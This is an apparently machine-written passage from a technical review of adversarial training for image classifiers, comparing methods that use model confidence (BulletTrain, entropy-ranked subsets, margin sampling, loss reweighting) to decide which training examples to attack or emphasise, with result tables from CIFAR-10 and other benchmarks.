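# Selecting training examples by model confidence in adversarial training

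## Adversarial training and the ways to select examples by confidence

Adversarial training trains a classifier, usually a neural network that labels images, so that small malicious changes to an input do not change the label. Networks trained in the usual way have almost no resistance to such changes. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained one on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, and it labelled 95% of the test pictures correctly. When an attack could change every pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which a person would hardly notice, the network got every picture wrong.

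Adversarial training adds such altered pictures to the training data under their correct labels. It is one of the few defences that have held up against strong attacks, but it is slow because the training program has to compute a new attack on each picture every time it uses that picture. Researchers have therefore asked whether every picture needs the same treatment. One family of methods uses the network's confidence in its answer, which takes little computation, to decide which examples to attack, emphasise, postpone or drop.

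### The objective and the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, θ stands for the network's weights, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label. The perturbation δ may change each pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget, which is often 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with pixel values from 0 to 1. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each input that makes the loss largest. The outer minimisation is the training, which finds the weights that make the average of these losses smallest. The formula is attractive because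 a good solution would come with a guarantee. If the loss is low at the worst permitted δ, it is low at all the others, so no attack within the budget can succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so an attack approximates it. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which treats one input as follows:

1. Add a small random perturbation, within the budget, to the original input.
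2. Run the result forward through the network to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient, which shows for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Wherever a pixel value has moved further than ε from the original, pull it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from the second step until N attack steps are complete.

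Each round replaces δ with clip(δ + α·sign(∇L), −ε, ε). The program then updates the weights on the perturbed input as if it were an ordinary training example. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size α = 2 with a budget of ε = 8. They justified the weight update with Danskin's theorem, which implies that following the gradient at the worst-case point also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly cover networks with kinked activation functions or attacks that find only an approximate maximum, so they relied on observing that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images. The final losses were close together, which they took as evidence that no attack based on gradients alone would find a much higher loss.

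The extra computation comes from the second step of the procedure. Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, as does each weight update. Ordinary training needs only the pair of passes for the weight update, so an N-step attack raises the number of pairs per example from one to N + 1, or eight for a 7-step attack. Measured times roughly agree. Shafahi and colleagues reported 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for 7-step adversarial training, just under 7 times as long.

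One remedy is to cut N for every example. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, used a single attack step from a random starting point, so an epoch (one pass through the training data) required about as much computation as two ordinary ones. After 12 minutes of training, their network had 46.1% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. Seven-step training with the same engineering shortcuts took 69 minutes and reached 50.7%. But when they lengthened the single step from 10/255 to 16/255, accuracy under PGD fell to zero, a failure they call catastrophic overfitting. Another remedy is to keep the strong attack but apply it only to selected examples.

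### Testing a robust network

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under an attack, and the figure means little unless the attack is named. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps (PGD-7) and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps (PGD-20). These robust accuracies are upper bounds on the network's true robustness, since a better attack may fool it on more inputs.

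PGD can greatly overestimate a network's accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this partly to PGD's fixed step size, which suits some networks badly, and partly to the loss it normally maximizes, the cross-entropy. This loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, and its gradient shrinks towards zero as that probability approaches 1. When a network's outputs are extreme, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, so the attack has no direction to follow even if an adversarial input lies close by. Multiplying a network's raw class scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing any of its decisions. For one published defence, a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss left an accuracy of 79.7%, while a fuller test left 40.2%.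 Dividing the raw scores by a constant was enough to make the PGD estimate much more accurate.

AutoAttack is a fuller test, which Croce and Hein assembled from four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested 49 published models with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported for all but one model, and for 13 models it was more than 10 percentage points lower. AutoAttack has since become a common test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists AutoAttack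 results for more than 120 defences.

Methods that treat examples unequally have fared poorly under AutoAttack. Max-margin adversarial training, which adapts the perturbation budget to each example, had a reported robust accuracy of 47.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.0% for the plain method of Mądry and colleagues. AutoAttack lowered these figures to 41.4% and 44.0%. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) compared several methods that concentrate on examples near the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Almost all of them beat plain adversarial training under PGD-20 but fell below it in AutoAttack's worst case. A gain under PGD alone may therefore mean only that the network is harder to fool with PGD, while other attacks work as well as before.

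### Confidence scores on one output

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. For example, if a network with three classes gives the logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Their total is about 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Researchers have computed all of the following scores from logits or probabilities like these.

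| Score | How to compute it | If the first class is true | If the second class is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | The largest probability | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Entropy | Minus the sum of p·ln p over the classes | 0.83 nats | 0.83 nats |
| Variance across classes | Mean squared distance of the probabilities from their average, 1/3 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| True-class probability | The probability of the correct class | 0.67 | 0.24 |
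| Probability margin | True-class probability minus the largest other probability | 0.42 | −0.42 |
| Logit margin | True-class logit minus the largest other logit | 1 | −1 |

Unlike the other scores, entropy decreases as the network becomes more confident. It is zero when the network is certain and reaches its maximum, 1.10 nats for three classes, when all classes are equally likely.

Top probability, entropy and variance across classes need no label, so their scores stay the same whether the network is right or wrong, as the last two columns show. The true-class probability and both margins need the label. Labels are already available in the training data, but using them changes which examples a method selects. An example that the network gets wrong with great certainty has low entropy, so it appears already learned, yet either margin ranks it among the worst in the dataset. *BulletTrain*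 (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) accounts for this by putting a minus sign before the variance whenever the prediction is wrong.

In the table, "prediction variance" means the variance across the class probabilities of a single output, which is high when the network is confident. *Active Bias* (Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum, 2017) uses the term for the variance of an example's true-class probability over the times it comes up in training, which is high when that probability fluctuates.

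The scores also depend on the scale of the logits. Multiplying logits of 2, 1 and 0 by ten leaves the predicted class unchanged but raises the logit margin from 1 to 10 and the probability margin from 0.42 to 0.9999. The same rescaling keeps PGD from finding adversarial examples. This dependence on scale is some reason to be cautious about reading either margin as a distance.

### What a score can control

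A training program can use an example's score in five ways. The score can determine whether the program attacks the example or trains on the clean version, and it can set the number of attack steps, as in BulletTrain. It can also set the weight on the example's loss, which changes how much the example influences the next update. Finally, it can determine when the example enters training, or whether the program removes it altogether.

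Only some of these methods save computation. With a 7-step attack, leaving half of the examples unattacked reduces the average from 8 pairs of passes per example to 4.5, plus a forward pass for scoring if the program has not already made one. Removing the same half reduces it to 4 pairs for each example in the original dataset. Postponing examples saves computation only until they enter training. Weighting saves nothing per epoch because the program still attacks every example, so it can shorten training only if the network needs fewer epochs. The margin-based weighting that Kanai and colleagues describe uses the network's output on the attacked input, so the program must run the attack before it can compute the score. To decide whether to skip an attack, the program needs a score from the clean input or from an earlier epoch.

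### Hard example mining, curricula and the dispute

Concentrating on difficult examples is older than adversarial training. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, trace the practice to the face detectors that Sung and Poggio built in the mid-1990s. An object detector may see 100,000 patches of background for every object, and most are easy to classify. Sung and Poggio began with a small random set of background patches and added those on which the current detector raised a false alarm. Later researchers applied the idea to support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible margin. The program keeps a working set, discards the examples that the model classifies correctly beyond the margin, adds examples that violate the margin, retrains and repeats. This provably arrives at the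 same solution as training on all the data, usually from a small part of it. No such proof exists for the variant used with neural networks, though it can work well. Shrivastava and colleagues' online version computes the loss on about 4,000 candidate regions from two images and updates the network on 128 with high loss. With one network, it improved detection precision by 2.4 points over the earlier rule of thumb for selecting regions. BulletTrain's designers cite hard example mining as part of their inspiration.

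Curriculum learning, by contrast, starts with easy examples. In *Curriculum Learning*, Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009) defined a curriculum as a sequence of weightings over the training data that begins with easy examples, never lowers the weight of any example, increases the variety of the mix at every stage and ends with the full dataset at equal weight. In one small experiment, they trained support vector machines on 50 points from two overlapping clouds. Error averaged 17.1% with all the points and 16.3% without those that fell on the wrong side of the best possible boundary. They interpreted this as a sign that the difficult points had confused the learner. But identifying those points required knowing the best boundary in advance, and it is unknown for real data. Self-paced learning, which the survey *Curriculum Learning* (2021) traces to Kumar and colleagues in 2010, avoids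 this problem by using the loss of the model being trained to judge how easy each example is, and it admits harder examples as a weight grows.

Both strategies have worked, in different conditions. Chang and colleagues observed that easy examples help when the data contain many outliers or wrong labels, whereas hard examples can speed up training on clean data, because examples that the network already gets right produce small gradients. The strategies also conflict partly because "hard" has two meanings. *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks* (2019) measures an example's difficulty by the lowest loss that the best models reach on it. An example can be easy in that sense and still have a high loss under the current network. *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* proves for linear regression that, among equally difficult examples, those with higher current loss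 give faster convergence. The ideal example would then be one that the network gets wrong now but could easily get right. A single confidence score from a half-trained network cannot identify such examples, because the score reflects only the network's current state.

The two traditions give opposed recommendations for adversarial training. One camp favours low-confidence examples. If the network classifies an input correctly and with high confidence, the attack will probably fail, and the program will have used eight pairs of passes on an example from which the network can learn little. This camp prefers boundary examples, which the network classifies correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked. The other camp starts with easy examples and limits the use of the hardest. Low-confidence examples include ambiguous and mislabelled ones, an attack makes them harder still, and the network's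 confidence is unreliable early in training. This view gets some support from Mądry and colleagues, who found that small networks trained against PGD from the start ended up predicting one class for every input, although they could learn to classify clean pictures. That experiment varied the size of the network but not the order of examples, so it shows only that an attack can make the task too hard for a network to learn.

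Four questions divide the camps:

1. Does confidence measure how far an input lies from the decision boundary? If it does not, a program that selects by confidence may spend its attacks on the wrong examples.
2. Does selection make a network reach a given robustness in fewer epochs, or does it only make each epoch cheaper?
3. Does selection shift the decision boundary, and if so, does the extra room around the favoured examples come at the expense of the neglected ones?
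4. Do the hardest examples teach a network something about robustness that carries over to new inputs, or does the network merely memorise them?

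## The case for attacking mainly low-confidence examples

An attack usually fails on an input that the network classifies correctly with high confidence. As the network becomes more robust, it classifies more of the training set this way, so a growing share of the attack computation goes to inputs that barely affect the weights. If the network's confidence on the clean input predicts which attacks will fail, the program can skip or shorten those attacks and run the full attack only on inputs whose predicted label the attack might change.

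Hua and colleagues built BulletTrain on this argument and extended it to examples that the network gets wrong without any attack. Because these examples already have a high loss, Hua and colleagues see no need to make them harder. BulletTrain therefore concentrates on examples that the network gets right but with low confidence.

### Three groups of examples

BulletTrain's definitions place every training example in one of three groups:

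- **Outliers**: the network misclassifies the clean input.
- **Boundary examples**: the network classifies the clean input correctly and the attacked input wrongly.
- **Robust examples**: the network classifies both correctly.

The groups depend on the current network, so examples move between them. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the robust group grew and the outlier group shrank during training. The boundary group was small compared with the other two, which is why concentrating attacks on it could save so much computation.

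To find out how much each group matters, Hua and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST for ten epochs with a budget of ε = 0.3. They first used a ten-step attack on each batch to assign every example to a group. They then gave one group no attack steps and tried between zero and seven steps on the other two. The baseline, seven steps on every example, gave a robust accuracy of 90.6% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. No combination reached 40% when boundary examples got no steps. The best combination was about one point above the baseline when outliers got no steps, and 1.4 points below it, at 89.2%, when robust examples got none.

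The collapse without boundary attacks is far too large to be noise. The one-point gain is less certain, because it compares the best of many combinations with a single baseline. The experiment also relied on perfect sorting, and a ten-step attack on every example takes more computation than the seven-step training it was meant to speed up. The experiment therefore gives an idea of what selection could achieve if the program could identify the groups with almost no computation.

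### Sorting examples without attacking them

BulletTrain replaces the sorting attack with the signed prediction variance, which is negative whenever the prediction is wrong. For each batch, the program does the following:

1. Run the clean inputs through the network and compute each example's score.
2. Put every example with a negative score in the outlier group and give it no attack steps.
3. Take the highest-scoring examples, up to the estimated robust share of the batch, as the robust group and give them a short attack.
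4. Treat the remaining examples as boundary examples and give them the full attack.
5. Update the weights, then update the estimate of the robust share.

The third step needs an estimate because the program cannot know the true robust share without attacking everything. BulletTrain uses a moving average over earlier batches:

$$F_R \leftarrow p\,F_R + (1-p)\,\gamma\, r$$

Here r is the share of the latest batch that the network classified correctly after the attack step, p determines how slowly the average moves, and γ is a safety factor between 0 and 1. The average starts at zero, so at first the program treats every correctly classified example as a boundary example. Later in training, a batch of 100 might contain 18 misclassified examples while F_R is 0.54. The program then assigns the 54 examples with the highest scores to the robust group and the remaining 28 to the boundary group. Only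 the order of the positive scores matters, so the program doesn't need a fixed threshold, which would become outdated as the network grew more confident.

Hua and colleagues introduced γ because the scores of boundary and robust examples overlap, and making the robust group too small is safer than making it too large. γ also limits a feedback effect. The share r is computed from the same inputs that the network trains on, and examples already in the robust group have had only a short attack or none. A full attack might have made the network misclassify some of them, so r tends to be too high. If robust examples got no attack steps and γ were 1, each would count as a success because the network had classified its clean version correctly, and the group would tend to keep growing. Accuracy hardly changed for values of γ between 0.65 and 0.9.

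The choice of score also seems to matter little. Hua and colleagues found that the cross-entropy loss and the size of the gradient worked about as well as the variance. Their case depends on ranking examples roughly by how close they are to failure, and several scores that take little compute may do that.

### Speed and robustness on CIFAR-10

For their main tests on CIFAR-10, Hua and colleagues added BulletTrain to two existing forms of adversarial training. TRADES trains on the clean input and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions. MART gives extra weight to examples that the network misclassifies. Both already compute the network's output on the clean input, so BulletTrain's score requires almost no extra computation. They used WideResNet-34-10, a wide network with 34 layers, and a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255.

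The original methods used ten attack steps on every example. BulletTrain kept ten for boundary examples, used none for outliers and at most two, longer ones for robust examples. The expected speed-up follows from the average number of steps:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{N+1}{F_B N_B + F_R N_R + F_O N_O + 1}$$

The letters B, R and O stand for boundary, robust and outlier, F is a group's average share of the data, and N with a letter is its number of attack steps. The 1 in each half of the fraction is the weight update. In the TRADES run with two steps on robust examples, the shares were 0.28, 0.54 and 0.18:

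$$\frac{10+1}{0.28\times 10 + 0.54\times 2 + 0.18\times 0 + 1} = \frac{11}{4.88} \approx 2.3$$

The average example therefore received 3.88 attack steps instead of ten. The formula assumes that the hardware can run all independent computations in parallel, but the measured speed-up was almost as large as the calculated one. TRADES alone took 44.78 hours for 76 epochs on one graphics processor. BulletTrain made it 2.2 times faster, which reduces the time to about 20 hours.

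| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 | Calculated speed-up | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 1 | 1 |
| TRADES with BulletTrain, 2 steps on robust examples | 85.89% | 56.35% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| TRADES with BulletTrain, 0 steps on robust examples | 87.50% | 52.10% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| MART | 84.17% | 57.39% | 1 | 1 |
| MART with BulletTrain, 2 steps on robust examples | 86.60% | 58.74% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
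| MART with BulletTrain, 1 step on robust examples | 87.12% | 58.11% | 2.5 | 2.1 |

With two steps on robust examples, BulletTrain roughly halved the training time and lost almost no robust accuracy with TRADES. With MART, it gained some robust accuracy. As the third row shows, removing the two steps from these confidently classified examples lowered robust accuracy by more than four points. Attacks on them are therefore not wasted, though they need far fewer steps than boundary examples.

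Longer attacks did not reveal a weakness in BulletTrain. Under PGD-100 with ten restarts, TRADES had a robust accuracy of 54.32% with BulletTrain and 54.33% without it. Under PGD-1000 with five restarts, it had 54.41% and 54.49%. These checks rule out that BulletTrain's network resists only short attacks, but they all use versions of PGD. Hua and colleagues did not test BulletTrain with AutoAttack, which undid the gains of similar methods in the comparison by Kanai and colleagues, so BulletTrain's robustness to other kinds of attack remains unclear.

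A simpler way to save time is to shorten the attack on every example. Hua and colleagues compared BulletTrain with the single-step method of Wong and colleagues, which left TRADES with a robust accuracy of only 4.48%. This is a weak baseline, because the method had collapsed, and Wong and colleagues had shown that a well-chosen step size can prevent this. A fairer comparison is with two steps on every example, which made TRADES 3.0 times faster and gave a robust accuracy of 50.56% under PGD-20. BulletTrain was just as fast but distributed the steps unevenly, with three on boundary examples and two on robust ones, and reached 55.93%, more than five points higher.

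This is the best evidence for BulletTrain, but it doesn't settle whether confidence was the right basis for allocating attack steps. Training could instead give ten steps to a random 28% of each batch and few or none to the rest. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from mixing strong and weak attacks, and the confidence score would add nothing. Later studies included such a random control.

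### Fixing the attacked subset in advance by entropy

BulletTrain sorts every batch anew, so an example that is not attacked in one epoch may get a full attack in the next. Other researchers fix the subset before adversarial training begins. For example, *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?* (2023) uses a simple attack on the whole training set to find the examples most prone to fail, then attacks only those during adversarial training. It reports comparable robustness with training 2 to 3.5 times faster.

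Losch, Omran and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Training Without Perturbing All Examples*, used entropy instead of an attack to select the subset. Their main aim was to learn whether a network becomes robust on examples that it has never seen under attack. They first trained an ordinary, non-robust classifier on the full training set and saved it at several points. For each example, they averaged the entropy of the class probabilities over M saved versions:

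$$\bar H(x) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{e=1}^{M}\sum_{i} p_{e,i}(x)\,\ln p_{e,i}(x)$$

Here p_{e,i}(x) is the probability that version e gives to class i. They ranked the examples from highest to lowest entropy, or from least to most confident. They then trained a new network on all the examples but attacked only those at the top of the ranking. The averaging makes the score less dependent on any one moment in training. However, the ranking cannot adapt as the robust network develops, and it comes from a classifier with almost no robustness.

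The main experiments used 7-step PGD and limited the overall length of the perturbation (its L2 norm) to 0.5, instead of limiting the change to each pixel value. Accuracies under the two kinds of limit are not comparable. Losch and colleagues tested with AutoAttack throughout, which makes their results harder to dismiss than those of BulletTrain. On CIFAR-10, attacking the highest-entropy examples gave the following:

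| Share of training examples attacked | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| 20% | 91.2% | 59.1% |
| 30% | 90.5% | 63.3% |
| 50% | 89.4% | 66.3% |
| 80% | 89.4% | 68.7% |
| 100% | 89.2% | 69.0% |

With half the attacks, the network came within three points of full adversarial training. With a tenth of the examples attacked, it still had three quarters of the full method's robust accuracy. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet-200 (larger photographs in 200 classes).

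But Losch and colleagues also attacked random subsets of the same sizes, and these did about as well on all three datasets. Only subsets of the most confidently classified examples were clearly worse. This supports the claim that easy examples contribute least, but gives little support to the claim that a program should seek out the hardest ones. Losch and colleagues suspected that variety among the attacked examples matters more than closeness to the decision boundary. A random subset provides variety without any scoring, but they did not test the effect of variety separately.

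Robustness also spreads from attacked examples to others, which helps to explain why a random subset can suffice. One set of experiments attacked only one of CIFAR-10's ten classes during training. Attacking only cats gave a robust accuracy of 37.8% on the other nine classes, compared with 17.1% for attacking only cars and almost zero for an ordinary network. Attacking cats even gave higher robust accuracy on trucks than attacking cars did (53% against 35%), although cars look more like trucks. Cats have the highest average entropy of any class, so here low confidence identified the more useful examples. But on the larger datasets CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, choosing classes at random gave about the same overall robustness as choosing those with the highest entropy.

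Losch and colleagues also compared entropy with BulletTrain's signed variance on CIFAR-100, using each score to fix in advance which examples to attack. The two scores gave similar results. With 5,000 of the 50,000 examples attacked, entropy gave 21.0% and signed variance 22.3%. With 25,000 attacked, the figures were 38.0% and 38.1%.

Attacking only the hardest examples can also destroy robustness. When Losch and colleagues switched to the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel value and attacked the 10% of examples with the highest entropy, robust accuracy fell to zero on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared this to the catastrophic overfitting seen in single-step training. Using more, smaller attack steps reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Training did not collapse when they attacked random subsets of the same size or subsets of the easiest examples. Attacking a small subset chosen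 purely for low confidence therefore carries a risk that random selection avoids.

Losch and colleagues gave no training times, but counting forward and backward passes suggests that using a 7-step attack on only half the examples would make training about 1.8 times faster. However, ranking the examples by confidence requires an ordinary classifier. If that classifier trains for as many epochs as the robust one, it adds one forward and one backward pass per example in each epoch, which reduces the speedup to about 1.45 times. Choosing half the examples at random requires no classifier, so it keeps the full speedup.

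### Sampling by logit margin

Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, returned to selection within each batch and avoided the preliminary classifier. Their score is the logit margin m(x), which determines how likely the program is to attack an example:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{|m(x)| + c}, \qquad P(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_j w(x_j)}$$

The small constant c prevents division by zero, and the sum runs over the batch. Suppose four examples have margins of 0.1, 1, 5 and −5. Their chances of being picked in a single draw are about 88%, 9%, 2% and 2%. Because the formula ignores the sign of the margin, a confidently misclassified example is as unlikely to be attacked as a confidently correct one. This agrees with BulletTrain's treatment of outliers, except that examples the network only just gets wrong are still likely to be picked. The selection also barely depends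 on the overall scale of the logits, a useful property that Ye and colleagues do not mention. Multiplying every logit by ten divides every weight by about ten, which leaves the probabilities almost unchanged.

An untrained network's margins mean little. For the first two epochs, the program therefore selects examples at random, and margin sampling begins in the third. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues attacked a quarter of each batch with 10-step PGD and trained on a mixed loss:

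$$L = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\ell\big(f(x_i^{\text{adv}}), y_i\big) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

S is the attacked subset, B is the batch size, ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, and λ sets the importance of clean accuracy. The first term averages over only the attacked examples, so when a quarter of the batch is attacked, each attacked example counts four times as much as it would in an average over the whole batch. Losch and colleagues provide some independent support for this emphasis. When they attacked 10 of CIFAR-100's classes and reused the network's features for CIFAR-10, extra weight on the attacked classes raised robust accuracy from 8% to 30%.

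On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer network), margin sampling reached a robust accuracy of 40.25% under PGD-40. Attacking every example gave 38.02%, and attacking a random quarter gave 30.23%. On MNIST, the corresponding figures were 91.25%, 91.14% and 88.98%. Taken at face value, the ten-point lead over random selection on CIFAR-10 is the clearest evidence in this literature that selecting examples by confidence works better than selecting them at random. Ye and colleagues also tried selecting examples whose gradients pointed the same way as the batch average, which gave 32.19% on CIFAR-10, barely better than random selection.

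The first of several weaknesses in these results is that the speedup is smaller than reported. Training on CIFAR-10 took 198.53 minutes with selection and 255.62 minutes without. Ye and colleagues describe this as nearly a twofold reduction, but selection made training only 1.29 times faster, saving 22% of the time. Full training needs 11 pairs of forward and backward passes per example, while selective training needs 3.75 (2.5 for the attacks, 1 for the clean loss and 0.25 for the adversarial loss). Based on these counts, selection should make training almost three times faster, so something other than these passes must have taken up much of the running time.

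The comparison with full adversarial training is also weak, because that baseline performed badly. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by attacking every example, and it reached a robust accuracy of 50.34% under PGD-100 and 46.74% under AutoAttack. Ye and colleagues' baseline was 12 points lower under a shorter attack. Margin sampling beat that baseline by two points, so it was still about ten points below what full training can achieve.

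The test itself is also open to doubt. Ye and colleagues reported that a network trained without any attacks kept 11.55% accuracy under PGD-40. Such a network normally gets every attacked picture wrong at this budget, as the one trained by Shafahi and colleagues did. The attack may therefore have been too weak, which would make all the robust accuracies too high. AutoAttack would have been a useful check, but Ye and colleagues give only PGD-40 results in their tables, even though they list AutoAttack in their test setup. They also don't give the spread over repeated runs, so the two-point lead over full training could be chance.

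### Tests of selection in 2026

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues reran margin sampling as a baseline for their own method in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (October 2026). They used PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, attacked 20% or 30% of each batch, and averaged three runs. The table shows their results under PGD-50 beside the original results under PGD-40.

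| Study and dataset | Share attacked | Random subset | Margin sampling | Every example attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 25% | 30.23% | 40.25% | 38.02% |
| Asante and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 20% | 31.95% | 31.92% | 36.09% |
| Asante and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 31.00% | 31.46% | 36.09% |
| Asante and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 20% | 10.22% | 12.83% | 14.21% |
| Asante and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 30% | 8.73% | 13.37% | 14.21% |
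| Asante and colleagues, Tiny-ImageNet | 20% | 8.79% | 5.85% | 8.81% |
| Asante and colleagues, Tiny-ImageNet | 30% | 7.83% | 6.05% | 8.81% |

On CIFAR-10, the ten-point lead over random selection disappeared. Margin sampling did better than random selection on CIFAR-100 and worse on Tiny-ImageNet, which has small photographs in 200 classes. It never matched full adversarial training. Asante and colleagues had an interest in making their own method look good, and their full-training baseline on CIFAR-10 is even lower than that of Ye and colleagues. Their figures therefore don't settle how well margin sampling works, but they do show that its lead over random selection depends on details of the setup.

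On CIFAR-10, full adversarial training took 18.73 minutes, while margin sampling took more than five times as long (98.61 minutes with 30% of each batch attacked and 99.94 with 20%). A margin requires only one forward pass, so the method as Ye and colleagues describe it cannot explain the extra 80 minutes. Asante and colleagues' program was probably inefficient. Still, neither study measured a saving close to the one expected from the number of passes.

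Asante and colleagues argue that the margin is the wrong score because it describes the network at a single point, and the output can change steeply nearby even when the margin is wide. They instead alter a copy of each picture, for example by flipping it or erasing part of it, and divide the change in the logits by the change in the picture. They then attack the examples with the highest ratio. With 20% of each batch attacked, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50 was 38.49%, higher than with either full training or margin sampling. Training took 16.13 minutes, slightly less than the 18.73 for full training. On CIFAR-100, the time fell from 36.63 minutes to 15.95. The two datasets have the same number of training pictures, all the same size, so it is hard to explain why full training took twice as long on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 accuracy is also well below the 50% that Wang and colleagues obtained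 with full training, so the new method still needs to be compared with a strong baseline and tested with AutoAttack.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and, as BulletTrain does, left misclassified examples unattacked. They then identified the correctly classified examples that an attack could cause the network to misclassify with a tenth of the usual budget, 0.8/255 instead of 8/255. Reducing the perturbation on these examples to 0.8/255, or removing it, had almost no effect on final robustness, while weakening the attack on all the other correctly classified examples reduced robustness severely.

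This result seems to contradict BulletTrain's MNIST experiment because the two studies define the boundary group differently. BulletTrain's group contains every correctly classified example that an attack can change within the full budget. The group of Wang and colleagues is a narrow subset of these examples, and their comparison group includes the rest. The subset is probably also much smaller than the remainder of the data, so weakening its attacks would remove less from training in any case. The result is still a problem for margin sampling, which is most likely to attack the examples with the smallest margins. If those examples are the ones in the subset, margin sampling uses many of its attacks where Wang and colleagues found that attacks made almost no difference. The problem affects BulletTrain less because it gives the same ten attack steps to every example in its wider boundary group.

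## The case for weighting the loss towards low-confidence examples

A program can also favour low-confidence examples by attacking the whole batch at full strength and then multiplying each example's loss by a weight. The weight is usually larger the closer the network comes to misclassifying the example. Weighting was proposed to make the network more robust rather than to shorten training.

### The argument from limited capacity

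Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) make the main argument for weighting in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*. They observed that networks large enough to fit every clean training image cannot fit the attacked ones. They trained networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, and the error on attacked training images stayed well above zero. Adding many more parameters lowered the error only slightly. Larger perturbation budgets raised the error sharply, and at 16/255 a ResNet-18 had trouble fitting even the clean images.

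Their explanation is that adversarial training requires the network to give the right answer for every input close to each picture. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, and a perturbation budget of 8 allows up to 17 options for each, so one picture has as many as 17^3,072 variants. Fitting them all uses up much of the network's capacity.

Zhang and colleagues then argue that training should not divide this capacity equally among examples. They call examples far from the decision boundary "guarded" and those close to it "attackable". The number of guarded examples grew during training and jumped when they lowered the learning rate at epoch 30. From then on, most of each batch reinforced what the network had already learned. They blame this for robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on the test set while still rising on the training set. They argue that training should concentrate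 on attackable examples because these determine the boundary's position, much as the examples nearest the boundary do in a support vector machine.

Cross-entropy already favours low-confidence examples, so explicit weights may be unnecessary. The size of its gradient with respect to the true class's logit is 1 − p, where p is the true-class probability. This is 0.05 for an attacked example with p = 0.95 and 0.75 for one with p = 0.25, a fifteenfold difference without any weighting. Zhang and colleagues reply that a network trained on worst-case inputs learns to prevent large losses, so the size of the loss no longer separates important examples from unimportant ones, which they call the blocking effect. If this effect is weak, explicit weights count the same difference in confidence twice.

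The evidence for scarce capacity is also ambiguous. A network that fails to fit its data in 100 epochs may have too few parameters or too little training, and Zhang and colleagues count both as limited capacity. Robust overfitting also casts doubt on the argument, since a network that overfits has enough capacity to learn details of the training set that do not carry over to new images.

### Weights from attack steps and from margins

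As Kanai and colleagues point out, two prominent schemes, GAIRAT and MAIL, use the same normalised loss and differ in how they compute the weights:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i\,\ell\big(f(x_i'), y_i\big), \qquad \omega_i = \frac{n\,w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

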